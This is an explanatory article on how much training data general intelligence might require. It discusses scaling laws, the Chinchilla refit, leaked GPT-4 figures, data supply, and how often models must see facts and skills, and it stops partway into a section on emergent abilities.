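# How Much Training Data General Intelligence Needs: The Argument for Hundreds of Trillions of Tokens

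## The claim and the models it was made about

Some AI forecasters argue that language models will not become generally intelligent until developers train them on far more data than they used for the leading models of the early 2020s. A language model is a program that predicts text, and the models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT gain most of their ability by practicing this on an enormous collection of writing. Developers measure the collection in tokens, the pieces of text that a model handles one at a time, which average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on about 13 trillion tokens. Most of the argument concerns GPT-4 or its expected successors.

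The claim took shape in blog posts, podcasts and forecasts from 2022 onwards. It has no founding paper, and people who seem to agree about it can hold quite different versions.

The mildest version of the claim is that models of the present kind need far more data than GPT-4 had, with no figure for how much more. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, credits the essay *Chinchilla's wild implications* with the argument that training data would soon limit the growth of language models. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thought that developers had already used nearly all the available text, since eight billion people can write only so much that is new. But he suggested video and computer simulations as further sources.

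A stronger version puts the requirement at roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. In *Data, data, everywhere*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the data scientist Nick Gannon asked how much data it would take to "brute force" a system as generally intelligent as people across essentially all cognitive tasks. He used a target of 100 trillion tokens, which extends the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by one step. The target therefore describes what a successor to GPT-4 might use, and nobody in the episode measured how much data general intelligence requires. Gannon thought enough data existed, since a tally of everything from email to genomics came out orders of magnitude above the target. Scott Alexander extended a similar trend further at Astral Codex Ten in February 2024, but he doubted the supply. He roughly estimated that a model two generations after GPT-4 would need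 hundreds of trillions of tokens and the one after that quadrillions, and he doubted that all the world's text, images and video would yield even 100 trillion.

The strongest version of the claim is that models of the present kind need more data than anyone can supply, so general intelligence will have to come from some other method. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic, the Skeptic takes this position and puts the shortfall at a factor of 100,000. If the starting point is a corpus about the size of GPT-4's, that means roughly 10^18 tokens. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that bigger models, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in Patel's interview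 *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He called the data "very clearly finite", doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and concluded that the field was going back to research.

This strongest version combines two separate worries. The first is about supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that, if the trend it observed continues, training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The second is that the models generalise too poorly for any quantity of data to help, which strictly speaking is not a claim about how much data general intelligence needs. Patel's Skeptic remarks that if 20,000 years' worth of human reading has not produced human-level performance, two billion years' worth might not either.

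The distinction matters because different evidence counts against each version. A generally intelligent model trained on 40 trillion tokens would disprove the figure of 100 trillion but not the mild version. A reliable way of generating good artificial text would relieve the shortage without showing that the figure was wrong.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the model outputs gibberish. Developers then run the model through a corpus, a collection of text or other data they have assembled. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. This first and largest stage of training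 is called pretraining. In shorter stages afterward, developers train the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

Success is measured by the loss, which is the average error of the model's predictions. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. If the probability were always one in ten, the loss would be about 2.3. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because people do not write predictably enough. The loss is only a meaningful test on text outside the training corpus, which is why OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its internal code, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains.

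Barak equates 2,048 tokens with about 1,500 words. At that rate, a trillion tokens is around 730 billion words, or a little over seven million books of 100,000 words each.

Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch, so training for two epochs on a corpus of one trillion tokens counts as two trillion training tokens. Much confusion about corpus sizes comes from mixing up this total with the number of unique tokens, which counts the text only once.

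Training costs computation, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A standard rule, set out in irhum's tutorial *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens trained on. The six is roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. With a fixed budget of computation, then, doubling the size of the model halves the number of tokens it can train on. Data and model size compete for the same money, a trade-off behind most of the estimates in this debate.

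Finally, a corpus has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff, after which it contains little or nothing. A model therefore learns little or nothing from pretraining about later events.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published a good deal about how it trained GPT-3 but almost nothing about the size of GPT-4's corpus, so the figures people quote for GPT-3 are much better supported than those for GPT-4.

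| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion (published) | about 1.8 trillion, of which about 280 billion work on any one token (leaked) |
| Tokens trained on | 300 billion (published) | about 13 trillion, repeats included (leaked) |
| Training compute | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP (from the rule above) | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (leaked) |
| End of the data | 2019 for the main web collection (published) | September 2021 for the vast majority (published) |

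*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the sources of GPT-3's corpus, which held about 499 billion tokens: 410 billion from a filtered crawl of the web, 19 billion from pages that people had linked to, 67 billion from two collections of books and 3 billion from English Wikipedia. Training ran for only 300 billion tokens, so most of the web crawl went unused, but OpenAI trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over because it rated that text more highly. The amount of text available was not the constraint in 2020. According to the paper, the unfiltered crawl, at nearly a trillion words, was large enough to train the biggest model without repeating anything.

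OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset composition, citing competition and safety. It said that the model was trained to predict the next token using public and licensed data, and that a small amount of this data dated from after September 2021. According to Fortune (2023), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said at the launch that some of the improvement came from a larger model and more pretraining data, but he gave no figure.

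The figure of 13 trillion tokens comes from a paywalled report by Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) recounts how its details soon spread on Twitter and Pastebin, and Thompson's (2023) running page on the model preserves a fuller text. The leaked account describes GPT-4 as a sparse model, or mixture of experts, that has 16 large blocks of parameters and sends each token through only two of them. An earlier rumour had eight blocks of about twice the size, which gives nearly the same total number of parameters.

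The leaked numbers are at least consistent. Six times 280 billion parameters times 13 trillion tokens is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the leaked figure is 2.15 × 10^25. This is weak confirmation, because whoever compiled the list could have calculated one number from the other two.

According to the leak, OpenAI trained on ordinary text twice and computer code four times. If so, GPT-4's training data contained at most 6.5 trillion unique tokens, and fewer the more code it included. Alexander mentions a rival figure of 6 trillion for GPT-4, and Thompson estimates 16 trillion. These are all about 10^13, so the disagreement matters little to an argument made in powers of ten. Errors in the figures for earlier models can matter more. Gannon's trend starts with a trillion tokens for GPT-3, over three times the published number.

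The leaked text also contains an early version of the concern about data. Its writer estimated that OpenAI should have trained on about twice as many tokens as it did, based on the rule of thumb then used to divide compute between parameters and tokens. The writer took this as a sign that the company was struggling to find good tokens.

The claim that GPT-4 learned only from text until the end of its main training rests on the leaked account, so it is less certain than people often assume. According to the leak, OpenAI pretrained the model on text first, then attached a separate component for images and trained on about two trillion more tokens. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes pretraining on "text and image data" and doesn't mention this order. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI was summarising two stages as one.

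### What counts as general intelligence

How much data general intelligence needs depends on what "general intelligence" means. Barak found people using the term for anything from a perfect score on a school test to conscious superintelligence, and the people who made the claim about data did not all mean the same thing by it either.

Gannon's target was a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. This is the most common meaning of general intelligence, and the default when no other is given. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make it measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They gave AI systems tests adapted from those that psychologists use on people, and combined the results into a score from 0% to 100%. *Definitional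 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the results for systems of 2024 and 2025 as jagged, with high scores in areas that draw on knowledge and critical deficits in basic machinery such as storing long-term memories. On this definition, more data could raise one part of the score a great deal and another hardly at all, because extra text plainly supplies extra knowledge, while the ability to form lasting memories after training seems to depend more on a model's design.

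Automating AI research is a narrower goal. Dwarkesh Patel's Skeptic asks how much it would take to make an AI reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper, which he treats as the minimum for an AI that could carry on AI research itself. Such a system might still be very bad at other tasks, such as negotiating a lease. The definition is attractive because people would only have to supply enough data to reach this point, after which the AI could look for the remaining improvements, including ways to learn from less data. Yet the largest number in the debate, a shortfall of 100,000 times, belongs to this narrower goal. The Skeptic's test is demanding, since the AI must write a text as long as a scientific paper that could pass for a human's work. The difference between his figure and Gannon's 100 trillion is therefore not only a disagreement about data.

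Others would define intelligence by how quickly a system learns something new. Sutskever pointed out that a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard, since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. His example was a "super intelligent 15-year-old" who knows very little and is eager to start. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also favours speed of adaptation to new tasks, partly because it can be measured. GPT-4 fell short by this standard, as OpenAI listed among its limitations that it does not learn from experience. But Brown and colleagues showed that even GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from 10 to 100 worked examples within a single prompt, with no change to its parameters, and that larger models made better use of the examples. They noted that people usually need only a brief instruction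 or one or two demonstrations.

This last definition makes the number of pretraining tokens hard to interpret. Suppose a model needed a quadrillion tokens of pretraining and could then learn any new job in an afternoon. Someone who considered only the afternoon would call it a fast learner. Sutskever's comparison includes the pretraining. He says a teenager has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

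## Scaling experiments: how prediction error falls as data grows

Most of the token counts in this debate come, directly or indirectly, from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D. To make one, researchers train many small models with different values of N and D and measure each one's loss. They then fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to models that would be too expensive to train as an experiment. Most of these curves are power laws, so every tenfold increase in data, for example, shrinks the error by the same fraction.

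Labs rely on this method because they can usually afford only one run at the largest scale and must choose N and D before it starts.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The first widely used scaling laws for language models came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. Loss fell smoothly across both ranges. When data was the only constraint, doubling it lowered the loss by about 6%.

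They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget C between model size and data. The best model size N grew as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27, so a developer with a thousand times more compute should build a model about 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times more tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They noticed that their formulas would contradict one another at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the trends to break down by then.

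GPT-3 fits this advice, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. Other labs also built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a very different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. In all three estimates, the optimal N and D grew at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5, so a thousandfold increase in compute is best spent on about 32 times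 more parameters and 32 times more tokens.

To test whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better, DeepMind trained a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

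Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and is normally reduced over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended there. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points to other causes. Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by a model's last layer, used an initial warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and not tuned their settings to each model size. The paper also describes separate experiments by Pearce and Song, who reproduced the Chinchilla result without reducing the learning rate. Seemingly minor choices in small experiments had changed the recommended amount of data for a large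 model severalfold.

### The loss formula and its constants

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. The third term, which matters most here, is the extra loss from too little text to learn those patterns from. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula assumes every token is new, so it needs changing when a developer trains on the same text repeatedly.

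The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported error margins so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The errors arose because the fitting program stopped before it had found the best answer, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. Their paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone was enough to bias the predictions.

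| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The two versions are nearly the same for model size but differ in the floor and in the effect of data. The refit matches the recovered results better, but its value for B is still very uncertain.

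### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

With a fixed compute budget, C = 6 × N × D, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The change lowers the parameter term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. The loss is lowest when these two effects cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the two equations with the refitted constants give a model of about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. People round this to 20, Chinchilla's exact ratio. Because α and β are nearly equal, the ratio hardly changes as the budget grows. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both Chinchilla's design and the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found 20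 tokens per parameter to be nearly optimal on a different collection of text, the Pile.

The rule of 20 implies hundreds of trillions of tokens for very large models. Hoffmann and colleagues list 216 trillion as the suitable number for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Training such a model would take 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 600 times the leaked figure for GPT-4.

However, the ratio only describes how to reach a given loss with the least compute. It doesn't set a minimum amount of data, because a developer can reach the same loss with fewer tokens by training a larger model. With the refitted constants, a model four times larger than the optimum for Chinchilla's budget would need about 40% of the tokens and 1.6 times the compute. Even an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh of the tokens.

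### What each tenfold increase buys

For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the parameter term is about 0.015 with either set of constants, regardless of the amount of training text. The data term, B/D^β, shrinks as follows.

| Tokens trained on | Data term, original constants | Data term, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| 100 trillion | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.022 | 0.007 |

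Each tenfold increase in data removes about half of the remaining data term (48% with the original constants, 57% with the refit), but that term is already small at 10 trillion tokens. Going from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens would lower total loss from 1.79 to 1.73 with the original constants, or from 1.87 to 1.84 with the refit. A model that had assigned the correct next token a 20% probability would then typically assign it about 21%.

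Moving from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to the 13 trillion reported for GPT-4 lowers the data term by 0.15 with the original constants and 0.10 with the refit. Increasing the data a hundredfold from 10 trillion tokens lowers it by less than half as much.

The estimate of how much data is needed depends heavily on the choice of constants. With the refit constants, the data term falls as low at about 41 trillion tokens as it does at 1,000 trillion with the original ones. The blogger dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, used the original formula and concluded that near-perfect performance would take at least 1,000 trillion (10^15) tokens. Much of that figure may come from the fitting error. The two versions' values of E also differ by 0.12, which is more than the error could fall in either version from adding data beyond the first 10 trillion tokens.

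### Later measurements of the best ratio

Newer and larger experiments have revised the ratio both up and down. For Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, Meta estimated that the best ratio at its budget of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP was roughly 40 tokens per parameter, and that the ratio rises by about half for every thousandfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this rise, as the best model size in their experiments grew a little more slowly at high budgets than a power law would predict. They warned that they might still be overestimating how large models should be.

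Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need more text per active parameter than standard models. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a scaling law to over 280 training runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Under this law, the best standard model for a budget of 10^22 FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 88.6 billion tokens. The best sparse model with 32 blocks of parameters to choose from has 12.2 billion active parameters and is trained on 136.9 billion tokens. The ratio of tokens to active parameters rises from about 5 to about 11, which is still well below 20. At 10^20 FLOP, it rises more, from about 6 to about 37.

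Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, also found that as models become sparser, the best number of active parameters falls, which leaves compute for more tokens. It is unclear how sparse models should be. In experiments by Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, the predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest models they considered, in which over 98% of the parameters are inactive for any one token. They found a best level of sparsity only after accounting for the memory and communication limits of real computers.

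These differences have less effect on how much text a developer needs, because at a fixed compute budget the number of tokens grows only with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters. Moving from 20 tokens per parameter to 80 requires only twice as much text.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on what the model is for. According to *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), accuracy on trivia questions kept improving as the researchers added parameters, while accuracy on reasoning problems got worse once models had too many parameters for their data. This gives some support to the view that general intelligence will need more data than the usual rule suggests. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that the best ratio is lower when the data is of higher quality.

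*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. They spend more on training to save money on every later answer, so the ratio a company uses doesn't show what it considers necessary.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest runs used to fit the Chinchilla formula had 500 billion tokens. Predictions for 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens extrapolate to 200 and 2,000 times that amount. Chinchilla itself, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, was a successful test of the formula, but only slightly outside the original range.

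Many researchers fit scaling laws to models that all have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, such as 20 to 1. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make extrapolation go wrong. Parameters and data rise together in such models, so it is hard to separate their effects on the loss. The team trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters, some at 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 and others on a grid that paired every model size with every dataset size. Scaling laws fitted to the grid predicted new runs better than those fitted to the fixed-ratio runs in 97.3% of comparisons.

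Using a grid instead of a fixed ratio can greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. On Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio runs implied that a thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 83 times more tokens, while the grid implied about 9 times more. The grid estimate is also unreliable, because its fit put the floor E at zero. When Kricheli and colleagues tested training runs released by other groups, grids won only 47% to 50% of comparisons, so their advantage at larger scales is unproven. The original Chinchilla experiments ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, a wide enough spread to pass the team's test.

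The formula may also be wrong to add the parameter term to the data term, which implies that extra text lowers prediction error equally for small and large models. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which parameters and data interact. On runs from an earlier project, Farseer, that formula cut the error in predicting the effect of larger datasets by more than half, but the improvement was only about 6% for the runs farthest from the fitted range. If parameters and data do interact, the data terms calculated above would differ for a model of another size.

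Until recently, nobody could explain the value of the data exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on how much of the preceding text a model can make use of. Words that are far apart usually have only a weak statistical connection, and a model can learn such a connection only if its corpus is large enough to distinguish it from chance. More data therefore lets the model use more distant context. In this theory, ten times as much data multiplies the usable distance by three to four.

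The theory predicts the exponent at which loss falls as training data grows, using only two measurements of a corpus. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text, and the second is how quickly connections between tokens weaken with distance. The exponent is the first rate divided by twice the second. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this gives 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it gives about 0.141. The researchers then trained small models on both sets, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates.

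These exponents are much lower than the refitted β of 0.366. With an exponent of 0.141, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 136 times as much data, compared with about 7 times as much at 0.366. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Cagnetta and colleagues used different text and studied models limited only by data. But if the exponent depends on the statistics of the corpus, a curve measured on web pages may not apply to the emails, video transcripts or genomic data that people propose adding. The theory is also untested at the relevant scale. The models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for corpora of trillions of tokens.

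There is some evidence that the basic trade-off also holds for other datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a second web collection and on computer code, and again found that parameters and data should grow together.

### Loss and intelligence

None of these formulas gives the loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. dynomight tried to relate loss to ability by plotting it against scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, but had only three comparable models and told readers not to trust the fitted line. dynomight also pointed out that a model trained on garbage can reach a low loss by predicting garbage well.

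Even on ordinary text, two models with equal loss can differ in ability. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss.

Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in ability. Gopher and Chinchilla should differ in loss by only 0.03 according to the formula with the refitted constants, or 0.05 with the original ones. This is close to how much the loss of the 10-trillion-parameter model above would fall with a hundred times more data. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU and beat it on nearly every other test, though a better training algorithm may account for part of the gap. A developer can't predict from the loss curve alone whether a further drop of 0.03 would improve ability as much.

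## Experiments on what more data adds in knowledge and skill

A more direct way to connect data with ability is to count how often something appears in a model's training data and test whether the model has learned it. Researchers have done this for facts and objects in pictures, which are fairly easy to count. Skills such as arithmetic are much harder to count, so the evidence about them is weaker.

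### How often a model must see a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the contents of their corpora. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Such counts only roughly measure how many documents answer a question. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

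BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant training documents and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that obscure questions are not simply harder. To test whether relevant documents cause better answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus. They then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few.

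Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts so that they could control exactly how many times each fact appeared. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, so 2 is probably not a hard limit.

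Junk text made rare facts far harder to learn. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the junk reduced the useful knowledge that models stored by a factor of 20 if they saw each useful fact 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they saw each one 1,000 times.

These numbers give some support to the claim that models need hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens mentions a fact 100 times, a corpus with the same mix of text would need 100 trillion tokens to mention it 1,000 times. For a fact with 10 mentions, it would need 1,000 trillion. But repeated text also counts as exposure. In some experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the same biographies 1,000 times.

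Covering rare facts takes disproportionately more data because there are so many of them. The frequency of the k-th most common item in a corpus is often roughly proportional to 1/k^s, a pattern called Zipf's law. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) measured s at about 1.23 for 65,026 scholarly concepts. With that exponent, covering ten times as many facts takes about 17 times as much text.

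Smith and colleagues also found Kandpal's pattern in newer models. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. In 37 of the 38 models, recall tended to be better on topics with more published work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The study is observational, and the number of published works is only a stand-in for the number of mentions in training data.

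Model size mattered even more. According to the formula Smith and colleagues fitted, making a model ten times larger improves recall about as much as multiplying a topic's literature by 1,600. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of data, because a larger literature also contains more separate papers to remember. Still, they estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout.

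Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and found that newer open models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though developers have generally trained the newer ones on more text. More data seems to add little knowledge of obscure facts unless the model is also larger.

It is also unclear how many obscure facts a generally intelligent system has to memorise. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia passages found by a simple search, accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts. If the system is allowed to look things up, rare facts are a weak reason to want 100 trillion tokens. But rare text may be useful for more than trivia. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports a positive association between facts that appear exactly once in the training data and models' capacity for scientific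 discovery.

### Concepts in pictures

The best-known result about the need for exponentially more data comes from models that handle images, not from language models. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 10 versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and 24 image generators. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as types of animal, appeared in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images, and compared the counts with the models' performance on each concept.

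Every tenfold increase in examples raised performance by about the same amount. If 1,000 examples of a bird gave 40% accuracy and 10,000 gave 50%, reaching 60% would take 100,000. This is the "exponential" in the paper's title. The pattern held even after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern for facts.

The team also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image test, though the gap was narrower for larger models.

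Later work suggests that developers can avoid part of the problem without collecting more images. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that shows a model rare concepts more often. Its model beat a comparison model on rare concepts after seeing half as many samples, and did almost as well on common ones. Some concepts did not fit the straight line, including common ones on which the models did poorly.

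A model also doesn't need examples of every combination of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the frequency of individual objects predicts how well CLIP handles combinations of them that were absent from its training data. This matters because there are far more combinations than objects.

The link with frequency also seems to hold for newer vision-language models. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL were worse at recognising emotions with rarer names, such as contempt. Because the models' training data is unknown, the study used word frequency in English and Chinese as a proxy for frequency in that data.

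### Many separate skills and one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn skills much as they learn facts. In their account, predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

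An invented example shows how this could produce a smooth loss curve. Suppose that lacking a skill adds 1 to the loss on every token that requires it, and that a model learns a skill after training on 1,000 examples of it. Before training, the avoidable part of the average loss is 0.2.

| Skills | Each comes up once in every | Tokens containing 1,000 examples of each | Avoidable loss left after learning them |
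|---|---|---|---|
| 1 very common skill | 10 tokens | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 common skills | 200 tokens | 200,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 uncommon skills | 4,000 tokens | 4 million | 0.025 |
| 1,000 rare skills | 80,000 tokens | 80 million | 0.0125 |

Still rarer skills account for the last 0.0125. Each row takes 20 times as much text as the one before and halves the avoidable loss, so the loss follows a power law like those in the scaling experiments. Real skills would not fall into four distinct groups, so the steps would blend into a smooth curve.

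If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model trained on D tokens learns a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the avoidable loss is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). In the table, α is about 0.3, so the avoidable loss falls as D^(−0.23).

In the last row of the table, learning 1,000 skills lowers the loss by only 0.0125. If real models work like this, the small improvement in loss that the scaling formula predicts between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens could come from learning a great many rare skills.

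It isn't clear that real models work like this. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. They then examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. A few tokens became predictable suddenly at a certain model size, but for most tokens, predictions improved gradually as model size increased. This gradual improvement fits the theory only if most tokens depend on several skills at once.

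Michaud and colleagues also sorted 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of about 1.08, and they measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The result is compatible with the theory but not a demanding test of it. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

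According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Michaud and colleagues' account predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training. This may be because the account treats skills as independent, when learning one skill helps with learning others. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the account to derive a scaling law in which model size and unique data together limit the number of skills. The derivation assumes, but does not show, that training on the same corpus again adds no new rare skills.

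### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If a model learns each skill all at once, some abilities might appear without warning as developers add data and parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Such abilities would make it very hard to predict what a model trained on 100 trillion tokens could do.

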